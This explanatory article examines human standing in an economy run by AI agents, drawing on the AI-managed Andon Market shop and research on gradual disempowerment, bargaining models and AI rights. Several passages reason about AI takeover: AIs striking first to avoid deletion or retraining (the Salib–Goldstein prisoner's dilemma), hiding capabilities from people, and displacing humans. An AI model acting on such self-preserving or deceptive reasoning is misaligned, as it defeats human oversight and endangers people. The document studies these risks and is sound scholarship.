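# The moral and legal standing of humans in an economy run by AI agents

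## What it means for a person, a company or a machine to have standing

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks and makes decisions over time with little human direction. The standing of humans in an economy run by such agents is a question for moral philosophy, law and political economy. The question is whether firms and governments would still give weight to people's interests if machines did most of the work and made most of the decisions, and whether people could still keep what they own, earn a living and call on the state for help. No such economy exists, but a few small businesses already run on AI agents, and one of them shows how the law currently divides the roles.

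Andon Market is a shop in the Cow Hollow district of San Francisco that sells books, candles, prints and games. It opened in April 2026 and is run by an AI agent called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Andon Labs, the startup behind the shop, signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and instructed it to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) likened Luna's position to a chief executive's. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna has also muddled staff schedules and placed large orders that nobody needed. By mid-August the shop had made sales but no profit.

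The AI Luna does not legally own Andon Market, although the shop's website calls it "AI-owned" and carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner". Axel Backlund told ABC News, in an interview published by Good Morning America, that he and Lukas Petersson, Luna's two human creators, signed the lease. Their company, Andon Labs, provided the money. The law professor Sital Kalantry (2025) points out in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* that AI systems hold no assets of their own and that no court has yet granted one legal personhood. So when Luna orders a box of candles, Andon Labs is the legal buyer. A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, mentions consignment deals, under which a supplier owns the goods until they sell. Luna may have arranged those deals, but a contract needs a legal person on each side, and the company fills that role for the shop. A customer who tripped over the candles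 would likewise have to sue the company or the people behind it. Those defendants could not argue that Luna put the box there autonomously, because California now bars that defence, as Kalantry notes.

The hiring shows the same split. An agent can evidently do much of a manager's job without holding any of a manager's rights or duties. Luna chose two full-time workers, but Andon Labs employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the company wrote when it launched the shop, adding, "For now." The arrangement mattered in August, when one worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* presents the dismissal as the first time an AI fired a human. By Stan's account, however, Luna had written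 an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but went no further until people at Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

### Moral standing and legal personhood

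A being has moral standing if it counts in its own right when others decide what they ought to do. Someone who kicks a chair to pieces may wrong the chair's owner. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog. Legal personhood is a different matter: a legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties, such as owning property, making contracts and being sued. Lawyers divide legal persons into natural persons, who are human beings as the law sees them, and juristic persons, which are organisations that the law treats as persons for practical purposes. (Kalantry and other American writers say "juridical".)

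A seven-year-old child has moral standing and is a natural person. She can inherit and own a house, although an adult has to manage it, and she cannot vote or bind herself to most contracts. Andon Labs, a company, is a juristic person. It can hold a bank account and answer for itself in court, but hardly anyone believes that winding up a company wrongs the company itself, in addition to any wrong done to its owners, workers or customers. Most people think a dog's pain matters for its own sake, and cruelty laws protect it, but a dog cannot own anything and is itself legally property.

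Kalantry uses legal scholar Jessica Berg's theory to explain why a company has rights that a dog lacks. For Berg, anyone biologically human and born alive is a natural person. Anything else can qualify as a juristic person if it has morally relevant interests of its own, because it is sentient, conscious or able to suffer, or if its personhood serves natural persons and society. Companies meet the second condition because they let investors pool capital and limit their losses, and they give anyone harmed by the business somebody to sue. Berg adds that the rights of juristic persons should not infringe those of natural persons. Kalantry concludes that today's AI systems meet neither condition, because they are not sentient and their personhood would not benefit society enough to outweigh the harm. However, the facts about machine minds that bear on sentience remain in dispute, and the balance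 of benefit and harm can change with circumstances.

Personhood can also be divided. The legal theorist Visa Kurki, whom Kalantry cites, compares it to ownership, as a bundle of separate entitlements and burdens that need not all go together. A legislature could let an AI agent hold a bank account and give it nothing else. Likewise, an adult under guardianship may lose control of her money but remain a person in every other respect. Humans could therefore lose standing without any statute declaring that they are no longer persons, if the claims attached to personhood became hard to enforce or worth very little.

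### Property, income and welfare rights

Those claims are of three kinds. Property is what a person owns, such as a house, savings or shares. Income is what a person earns from work or receives from capital, for example as rent or dividends. Welfare rights are what a person can demand from the state, such as schooling, a pension or support when out of work.

Most households rely on all three at once. An invented American couple with a young daughter, for example, might earn $6,000 a month together, one as a hospital bookkeeper and the other as a shop worker. They pay $1,500 in taxes and social insurance and $1,600 on the mortgage, put $300 into a retirement fund and spend the remaining $2,600 on living costs. The fund holds $40,000. At a return of 4 per cent a year, it brings in about $133 a month, which would not cover their groceries. Their daughter attends a public school, and they count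 on unemployment insurance if they lose their jobs and a Social Security pension in old age.

Now suppose both wages stop. The family still needs $4,200 a month for the mortgage and living costs, so the retirement fund, even if they could draw on all of it without penalty, would last nine and a half months. Unemployment benefit would stretch that, but it runs out, and its size depends on what they used to earn. After that they would have to sell the house. Their pension would shrink as well, since it depends on their record of paid work. The wages were paying for the property and, through the tax and insurance system, building up the welfare rights. (A family that lives off its shares would feel all this far less, and might even gain if AI raised company profits.)

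One household can go through a spell without wages and recover, because taxes on other people's wages help to pay for its benefits in the meantime. If most households lost their wages together, taxes on work would raise far less money just as more people needed benefits. If output held up, the state could raise the money by taxing AI companies or their owners instead. Much of the disagreement over human standing stems from different views on whether the state would have a motive to do so.

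### How much work AI agents do now

The economy of late 2026 is a long way from that point, but agents already account for a large share of AI use. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. Agents accounted for 1.1 quadrillion of the roughly two quadrillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in the data. The sample covers about 2 per cent of the world's token use and may not resemble the rest. Tokens are also a poor measure of work, since an agent that rereads the same file uses tokens each time.

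In the same paper, Tsyvinski looked for effects on hiring in the text of 34.8 million job advertisements. Tsyvinski estimated each listed American firm's exposure to AI agents from how its share price moved with weekly agent use. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, growth in job postings was 2.11 per cent lower over the next six months and 3.20 per cent lower over nine. The drop was mainly in non-senior jobs, which the couple in the example would have reason to notice. Exposure to AI use in general had no clear link to hiring once Tsyvinski had accounted for exposure to agents. The effects are modest, and the measure is indirect because share prices reflect what investors expect. A job that a firm never advertises is also not the same as a dismissal.

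The usual measure of how long a task AI agents can manage is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the time skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, a pace that turns a one-hour horizon into an eight-hour one within a year. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that take humans far longer and found some abilities still growing exponentially.

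A time horizon is easy to misread because the tasks behind it are self-contained, largely in software, and have answers that a tester can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human benchmark to a new hire or a freelancer, who would need longer than an employee who already knows the project. Models do worse where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Running a shop for months also differs from these tasks, since it involves remembering a policy and dealing with a tardy employee. But the model running the shop keeps changing. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, and by December the screen in the shop, which KQED photographed, showed the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2.

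Petersson expects the gap to close quickly. He told Lichtenberg's magazine, *Fortune*, that full replacement was zero years away for a vending-machine business, perhaps two for something like Walmart and five for health care. He thinks the biggest threat to established firms is new companies "that basically have no humans in them at all". These are guesses from someone who makes his living from such experiments, but they describe the kind of economy in which the couple's three claims would all come under strain at once.

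### What would hold the claims up

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, co-wrote a paper on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines replace people step by step. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said that governments and corporations seeking growth would have an interest in marginalizing humans, "because humans, from their point of view, will be like these meddlesome parasites". He imagined people demanding, as "legacy beings", a large share of national output, and the machine side of society dismissing the demand as speciesist, a term from animal ethics for giving a being's interests less weight because of its species.

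Duvenaud offered the scene as an imagined future and did not claim that it must happen. But the worry applies to the invented household. The parents' mortgage relief, their pension and their daughter's school are all costs to an institution that has no use for the parents' work. What would make firms and states keep honouring such claims when they had nothing to gain by it?

Duvenaud's answer, the dependence argument, is that institutions serve people mainly because they need them, and will stop when they no longer do. Supporters of the shared-law view reply that humans are safest where humans and AIs rely on the same laws of property and contract, because an attack on human holdings would then put the AIs' own at risk. Supporters of the humans-only view would reserve legal personhood and final control of property for humans, as Idaho and Utah have begun to do by denying personhood to AI.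 By contrast, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a draft law the state is considering that would let AI agents manage companies. On the capacity view, moral standing depends on capacities such as feeling or reasoning, whatever a being's species or material, so humans would keep their standing even without any jobs, and some machines might come to share it.

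## The view that institutions will treat people as a burden once they no longer need them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose power because firms, governments and audiences find an AI cheaper or better than a person for one role after another. This could happen even if no AI seeks power, whereas warnings about AI often describe machines that seize it suddenly. The six authors also presented the argument at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud, one of the six, added a much more speculative story about where the paper's general mechanism might lead.

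### What keeps institutions in line today

In the paper's terms, an economy, a state or a culture is aligned with people to the extent that it produces what they want. People secure this partly through explicit control, meaning deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. The rest is implicit alignment, which arises because these systems cannot run without people. A hospital that needs a bookkeeper has to pay her enough to turn up. A government that depends on her taxes gains from keeping her healthy and in work, even if no official cares about her. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit alignment because they have never seen a society without it.

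Duvenaud pointed out that a plotter who declares himself president on the radio must still win over many soldiers, who may refuse. If a few people with administrator access could command a robot army, they would have hardly anyone to persuade.

On this account, automation weakens both supports. People without wages have less to spend, so their purchases steer the economy less. Politicians may still pass the laws, but if AI systems advise them on what to pass and then draft the text, voters have less influence. AI would also pursue existing bad incentives more effectively. Duvenaud's example was clickbait, which viewers regret watching and its makers know is poor. Giving each maker a loyal AI would not change what the market rewards.

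Weakness in one system then spreads to the others. A company that replaces its staff has more money and a motive to push for looser rules on automation and to encourage the public to welcome it. Looser rules bring more automation and more profit. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to consult its citizens. It may also have AI tools that shape what they read and believe, which would make it harder for them to organise. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts with culture, because people get from it the values they use to govern everything else. Its main evidence is that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics, though researchers still dispute how large that effect was.

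Feedback can also counteract the decline, as when lost jobs produce angry voters. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper casts people as onlookers and includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. This is a fair criticism of the paper's account of a smooth decline, but the machine-breakers had little lasting success, and strikes work because employers need the strikers to come back.

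How bad the outcome would be depends on whether disempowerment is relative or absolute, a distinction the paper applies to the economy, the state and culture. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but may live better than anyone does now. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need, however well the machine economy is doing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that people could stay numerous and prosperous while losing their say over the direction of civilisation. It counts the loss as permanent only if no realistic way of reversing it remains, and adds that depending on AI need not lead to such a loss.

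Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would remain comfortable after losing their influence, though many might accept that loss if their comfort were secure. Humans need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish, and without influence they would have little means of defending it. The paper concludes that this loss of influence could plausibly end in human extinction.

### Duvenaud's chain of steps

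In the interview, Duvenaud described how the comfortable version could lead to the fatal one, starting with economics. The usual answer to fears of mass unemployment is comparative advantage: someone who is worse at every task can still do something useful at some wage, because the better worker's time is limited. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but argues that dealing with a person has its own costs. Firms do not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. Suppose an AI can do a hospital's daily accounts for $5, while checking and waiting for the human bookkeeper's work costs the hospital $6. She is then too expensive even if she works for nothing. The reasoning is sound, but nobody knows when, or in how many jobs, the cost of involving a person would exceed the value of the work.

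Duvenaud expects many people to become full-time activists once most of the population lives on a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone regardless of work or means. He reasons that persuading the government to favour their group would be their only way to get ahead. Today, one person can usually earn more without leaving others with less, but if the UBI budget is fixed, one group's gain is another's loss. He conceded that people might instead campaign together for larger payments to everyone.

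Governments would then have reason to restrict protest. Duvenaud thinks states tolerate disruption partly because most people have jobs to go back to, and allow free movement partly because the economy depends on it. He cited Canada, where he believes officials would have kept COVID lockdowns longer if the country had not needed people at work. He also recalled the truckers who drove to the capital and honked for weeks, and said that in future no one will have big trucks. This is political judgement, and his examples can be read differently, since vaccines and public impatience also helped end lockdowns. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, saw a tension in predicting that people would lose political power while having more time and better tools for protest than ever. Duvenaud answered that they would lose power because of those advantages, as governments would crack down on protest that had become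 too effective.

The remaining steps in the argument are mostly conjecture. Growth-oriented institutions would dismiss human claims as speciesist, and many humans would side with the machines, some because they love an AI companion and others because they want to be on the winning team. The one real event Duvenaud could point to came in 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and tried to retire an older model, GPT-4o. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested until they got it back. He agreed that this was not a case of disempowerment, since people got what they wanted. It does show that people will press a company to spend resources on keeping an AI running, but not that they would rank the AI's claims above a neighbour's pension.

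The final step combines economics with a guess about values. Duvenaud first expects a long, comfortable period with cheap goods and little pressure on anyone. After the machine economy has doubled enough times, something basic such as land or power runs short. An acre that is home to ten to a hundred people could instead supply computers that run millions of virtual beings, so leaving it to humans becomes increasingly expensive. Ordinary economics explains that rising cost, but it doesn't imply what Duvenaud imagines next, that the government, or the rest of the economy, would come to regard the humans' way of life as "criminally decadent" and the virtual beings as more deserving.

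Wiblin asked why machines would want the last bit of Earth when they had the rest of the solar system, and why humans would not have secured a permanent reserve by then. Duvenaud replied that a reserve needs someone with the authority to bind everyone. A monkey in a forest beside a growing city may be safe if one government decides to protect the forest, but it is in danger if each new neighbour can clear a little more.

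He did not present any of this as proof. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how humans would end up "not capturing some small rent forever", where rent means income from what they own. He said such an income was plausible, and claimed only that people living on it would be "in a very vulnerable position".

### A model of when need protects people

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models when people would keep enough to live as well as they did before AI. In the model, humans and AIs bargain over a fixed stock of resources. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of the stock to be as well off as before. An AI that gives no weight to human welfare will hand over at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without humans. If it could produce 80 per cent of that output alone, it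 would give up to 20 per cent, and people could be better off than before, but if it could produce 95 per cent alone, it would give at most 5 per cent, and they would be worse off.

People can also gain from being able to do damage. If they can destroy 8 per cent of the AI's potential output when talks fail, the most it would concede rises from 5 to 13 per cent, which is enough to keep them above their old standard. But if the AI's output doubles and the damage stays the same size, the damage is only 4 per cent of output, and the most the AI would concede falls to 9 per cent. In general, people stay above their old standard only if the AI's dependence on them and the damage they can do add up to more than the share they need.

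Even where a good deal is possible, people may not get it, because an AI with a strong bargaining position need only pay them enough to keep them working or what they could keep if talks failed, whichever is more. So the model supports the dependence argument's pessimism about people nobody needs, but is less reassuring about people who are still needed. Duvenaud made a similar point about North Korea, whose government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. Comparative advantage is not enough either, because it means only that human work adds something, and what it adds must also exceed the share that people need.

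Once AI doesn't need people and has nothing to fear from them, they keep their old standard of living only if it gives enough weight to their welfare. In the model, that weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, must be at least *κx*/(*κx* + *b*), where *κ* is the AI's output per unit of resources, *x* is the share of resources people need and *b* is their welfare before AI, about 0.63. If *x* is a tenth, the minimum is 0.61 when *κ* is 10 and 0.94 when *κ* is 100. The figures depend on the units, but in any units, the more an AI can do with a resource, the more weight it must give to people's welfare to leave them any.

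That result assumes the AI has goals that no amount of resources would satisfy. If technology cuts what people need as fast as it raises what AI can do, *κx* stays constant and the minimum stops rising. Mohseni also grants that an AI which took nothing from people would leave them no worse off than before. The model also assumes that AI's independence and bargaining power grow. It does establish that needing few resources does not by itself protect people, because an indifferent AI still loses something on every unit it leaves to them. Horses were cheap to keep, yet most American horses and mules disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them.

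*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. In its model, AI systems sometimes fail, and people prefer to restore the ones that behave well, so good behaviour spreads. The advantage of behaving well shrinks as AIs learn to restore themselves, or as they become so numerous that each gets little human help.

### Human owners and customers

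Most criticism of the paper is about why people would lose control of machines they own. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, made this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he described as rough notes. He accepts that human wages will vanish, but argues that if AIs earn nothing, all income will come from capital, which humans own. If AIs do earn wages, competition from endless copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax those wages at more than half. Owners could have superhuman AIs invest for them. He also argues that machines may make most films, but people with money will decide which ones succeed, and that the same applies to culture generally.

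Kulveit replied to Davidson that people can own something on paper without controlling it. Britain's tax office, for example, collects revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Property also depends on a state willing to enforce it, and Kulveit thinks this dependence would grow once wages were gone. Davidson objected that property already depends on the state completely. Duvenaud's interview suggests that people with no labour to sell could not recover from losing everything, as people today can by earning wages.

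The comparison with kings is weaker than Kulveit and Duvenaud suggest. Duvenaud said that the British monarchy lost control of the state very gradually. Another participant in the discussion of Davidson's notes pointed out that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later kings gave up power peacefully. That history looks more like a violent takeover, followed by surrender elsewhere, than a gradual loss of control. Duvenaud's other example, the English aristocracy, fits better. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, but by his account they still missed most of the new wealth and ended up slightly poorer in a much richer country.

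Kulveit argued that culture forms consumers' preferences, so whoever produces most of it also shapes what people will pay for. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) makes a related point about a basic theorem of economics, which says that under certain conditions competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. If AI systems shape people's preferences, people's choices may no longer reflect their welfare, which would weaken the usual case for trusting the market. Davidson expects a correction, because people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are flourishing. That may work for a habit that ruins people within a few years, but it would work less well for an idea that harms their grandchildren.

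Davidson argued more broadly that the convincing versions of the story end either with misaligned AIs, which do not reliably do what their developers or users want, or with power concentrated in a few humans. Kulveit disagreed, arguing that a government's AIs might faithfully serve the government as an institution and leave its officials to rubber-stamp the results. Davidson asked why those officials would not notice and change the AIs' goals.

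Who is right makes little difference to a household with $40,000 in a retirement fund, which loses power even if a few human owners keep control of the machines. Davidson concedes that the economics points strongly towards such concentration. He suggests that the state give everyone a sum from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Mohseni adds a reason to expect concentration, which is that groups offering an AI the same thing undercut one another until none gains from the deal. Only those who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as chips, keep any leverage, and everyone else depends on their goodwill.

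### Warnings from loyal AIs

If the danger is a slow drift that nobody wants, good advice might prevent it. An AI that served the bookkeeper's family could warn them that a bill threatened their pension and help them find others in the same position. Duvenaud called this "the biggest reason for hope", but he doubted that a warning would be enough. Europeans could see the First World War coming but couldn't stop it, and employees can watch their company grow more bureaucratic and be just as unable to prevent it. He also doubted that governments would permit AIs that were fully loyal to ordinary people. A state that sensibly bars AI from helping bomb-makers may also bar it from organising an effective protest, leaving the public with "hobbled civilian versions". People could avoid these restrictions by running open-source models on their own machines. Duvenaud would welcome that if it could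 be done safely, but he expected fear of bioweapons to justify strict control.

Davidson thinks coordination would be fairly easy because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. Their leaders would face the same choices repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and truthful AIs could tell them where they were heading. He finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the AI labs would all let themselves be pushed aside.

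He also tried to argue the opposite. In the future he sketched, about twenty leading companies compete and customers prefer AIs that flatter them. Companies drop truthful models because those models make them look bad. Rival countries cannot check each other's AIs because each fears the other's inspector would pass on its secrets. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought changes on that scale were unlikely.

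The two sides also differ on when to act. Davidson would leave much of the work for later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them. Mohseni's model implies that people should act early. They can secure the best promise to share future gains while they can still halt AI development, since terms agreed later would reflect the AI's greater strength. They may also misjudge how long they have, because a capable AI that expects them to halt it has a reason to hide what it can do. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments, and urges them to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. Duvenaud expects AI to make agreements easier to reach and enforce, but he expects human influence to shrink at the same time, and he does not know which will happen first.

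Some legal scholars would leave the problem to ordinary politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through special companies with human owners. It responds to the objection that this would speed up disempowerment by arguing that the returns from automation will go to someone whatever the law says, and that the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment are political. That is reasonable while voters can still make governments act, but it does not answer Kulveit and colleagues, who expect automation to weaken voters' power to do this.

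### Rivalry between states

A government whose officials like their citizens would need a strong reason to repress them. Duvenaud thinks competition with other states would supply one. He expects any party in office to face foreign rivals that gain an edge by letting their citizens participate less, and this worries him more than one party taking over for good. Wiblin is unsure the pressure would be so fierce, especially while people still have wealth and the means to agitate. Davidson also asks how strong the competition would be, and wants concrete cases in which rivalry would push leaders to harm their own populations.

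At a 2025 workshop that Duvenaud helped to organise, one speaker argued that competition limits what states can spend on welfare, so an arms race ends up taking money from the poor. Another participant replied with a game-theory model in which two rival powers reach a stable balance and still spend heavily on their people. Duvenaud was pleased that someone had made a claim clear enough to rebut. However, the reply covers only two powers, and Duvenaud did not say whether the result holds for more.

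Jedlička doubts that all countries would go the same way. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and may absorb the shock better than the United States, while China's Communist Party can control how fast AI spreads. Such differences would make a single worldwide slide less likely, but Duvenaud worries that the more generous countries would fall behind.

Estimates of the overall risk vary widely. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the breakdown of democratic and egalitarian institutions as a tail risk, unlikely but very serious. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Duvenaud puts the chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, counting sudden takeovers as well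 as gradual decline. But he said the figure would fall to 5 or 10 per cent if he thought a future of freely competing machines was valuable in itself, so his estimate depends heavily on his values as well as his predictions.

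## The view that shared law and trade would protect humans

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live safely among machines that had no use for them, provided both lived under the same law. In 2009 he compared choosing what future robots should be like to choosing a country to move to. A worker wants a country that values her skills. A retiree cares less about that and more about low prices and whether anyone will rob her. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, Hanson wrote, humanity will be in the retiree's position. It will have little to sell, so it should worry much more about whether the robots respect its property than about whether they share its values. If the robots rely on the same law to keep the peace among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings for a very long time.

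Commenters objected that the robots might kill everyone. Hanson replied the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), that most societies contain groups that could wipe out a weaker one but rarely do. Duvenaud imagines institutions coming to see humans as parasites. In the 2009 post, Hanson pointed out that workers could see retirees the same way and take everything they own. But they would first have to organise a very large conspiracy, which is expensive, so it would pay only if the victims were rich enough. Each conspirator would also have to wonder who would be next. After short people killed tall people, for example, blond people might be the next target.

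Suppose, for illustration, that humans own 1 per cent of the world's wealth and AIs own the rest. Seizing the human share would make the AIs about 1 per cent richer. If the seizure also gave each AI a 2 per cent chance of being the next victim and losing everything, each would expect to end up worse off. The fear of being next therefore protects a small human holding better than a large one, and it offers no protection if the AIs can be sure that the seizures will stop with humans.

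Nearly every worker expects to retire, which gives retirees an advantage that humans would lack among AIs. Hanson relied more on integration. He argued that retirees have friends and relatives among the workers, would hear of a plot early and could suggest other victims, and that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations or slaves and their owners. In 1994, he had advised letting uploads, meaning computer emulations of human minds, live and work alongside everyone else and borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He warned against imposing especially heavy taxes on them or treating them as property.

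### Why each side would strike first

Current law treats AI systems as property. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, think this makes a war between humans and AIs more likely. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they consider AIs of roughly human ability that can plan strategically and have goals that partly conflict with ours. If such an AI shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the owner has good reason to delete it, and the police would take the owner's side. An AI that foresaw this would have reason to disable the owner first, along with anyone likely to help the owner.

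The model treats humans and AIs as two players. Attacking means permanently disabling the other side, and shutting the AIs down or retraining them counts as an attack by humans. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

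If the humans don't attack, the AIs get 3,000 by not attacking and 5,000 by attacking. If the humans do attack, the AIs get nothing by not attacking and 1,000 by attacking. The AIs do better by attacking in either case, and so do the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

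Only the order of the payoffs matters, but that order is an assumption. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might resemble a different game, such as one in which each side would willingly hold back if it trusted the other to do so. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has little more to lose. A law against deleting them might help, but not reliably. It would resemble a welfare reform for farm animals. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* gives the example of a rule that pigs must have more space, which improves their lives but lets the farmer go on using them. Humans could likewise still make a protected AI work entirely for them. This arrangement would work only if the AIs got more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans got more than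 the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. A total of 5,000 is enough to meet both conditions. If attacking caused slightly greater losses, so that a lone attacker gained only 3,999, the total would be too small. Humans would also bear the whole burden of the protection, so the AIs could expect them to withdraw it sooner or later.

### How contracts change the game

A peace treaty would not work either, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs and humans make ordinary small bargains instead. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals, and either side could sue if the other cheated.

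Each completed bargain in the model is worth 3 to each side, and the two can go on trading indefinitely. After 1,667 bargains, each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, so both do better by keeping the peace. This holds only if neither side knows which round will be the last, since a player who knew that trade was about to end would have no future trade to lose by attacking.

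The result is more fragile than it looks. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each round counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the gains from trade never add up to more than 3,000, however long the game lasts. To reach 5,000, the discount has to be below 0.06 per cent a round. (If a round takes a second, even that is a very impatient player, so much depends on how often the two sides trade.)

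The model also ends when one side wins, so it leaves out whatever the winner could then produce alone. An AI that could still earn 3 a round by itself after taking everything would always do better to attack. This makes the argument much closer to Duvenaud's than it first appears, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal fails once people have nothing to offer.

Supporters of this view cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. These findings make it believable that trade reduces violence, but they all concern people of similar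 abilities.

Rights do not guarantee peace even within the model, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant rights before AIs become dangerous, as a sign that they mean to cooperate. The sign would be believable because humans would have to give something up to send it. Salib and Goldstein think people would quickly unite to take the rights back after a failed AI revolt. That is probably right, but it makes the promise less reassuring to the AIs, since a peaceful AI could lose its rights because of another AI's revolt.

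Rights would also not make a difference to every AI. People can control a weak AI without giving it rights, and an AI that could defeat humanity without losing anything would have no reason to care about them. If the first candidates for rights are that powerful, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." Their proposal is for the AIs in between, which they expect to be a large group. Matthew Barnett, who also advocates economic freedom for AIs, shared an early version of the paper in a forum post with the same title, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), and wrote that it matched many of his own thoughts.

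### Rights to grant and rights to withhold

Companies already have most of the rights that Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have. A right to make contracts is useless to an AI whose owner can take the proceeds, so the AI also needs a right to hold property. It needs to be able to sue anyone who deliberately damages it, or people could force it to work by threatening to damage it. It would also need fair treatment in court.

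The two would not let AIs improve or copy themselves without oversight, or keep their affairs private. An AI that was improving fast might soon be able to win a war with few losses, and humans who saw this coming would have a reason to strike first. Copies could quickly outnumber people and act together. Privacy would let an AI build up strength unseen, and wars often start because one side has misjudged the other's strength.

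Granting AIs rights would also let courts punish them directly, by fining an AI that owns property or barring it from a market. Today courts can only punish the people behind it. Salib and Goldstein would use such fines and bans to stop AIs from buying weapons or political influence. They also suggest forbidding AIs to get better at certain jobs that people still do best, although this would deprive people of cheaper goods and services.

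*AI Rights for Human Safety* takes no firm position on whether AIs should vote. Immigrants and foreign companies can enforce contracts in the United States without voting, and governments seldom tax them so heavily that those contracts become worthless, because that would drive away trade. Goldstein and Salib (2026) warn in *Liberalism Forever* that if AIs could vote on equal terms, whoever could afford the most computers could buy an election, because copying an AI is cheap. They suggest excluding AIs that simply do what a particular person wants, since that person already has a vote. Governments might also cap the other AIs' share of the total vote.

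Their reasoning gives AIs little claim to welfare payments. They argue that guaranteeing AIs a share of public spending would not make peace more attractive, because AIs would gain only what humans lost. However, *Liberalism Forever* notes that AIs with very little wealth might want the state to redistribute money. Such AIs could join unemployed people in calling for higher taxes, then compete with them for the revenue.

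### The case from economic growth

Salib and Goldstein also think AI rights would make people richer. In *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, published by the Windfall Trust, they compare AIs under present law to serfs and other unfree workers. Workers who cannot keep what they produce have little reason to make an effort or invent anything, and their owners may keep them out of the jobs where they would be most useful. OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to let its best models do research for Anthropic. The main evidence is historical, including a study which found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39 to 86 per cent and its total output by nearly 18 per cent.

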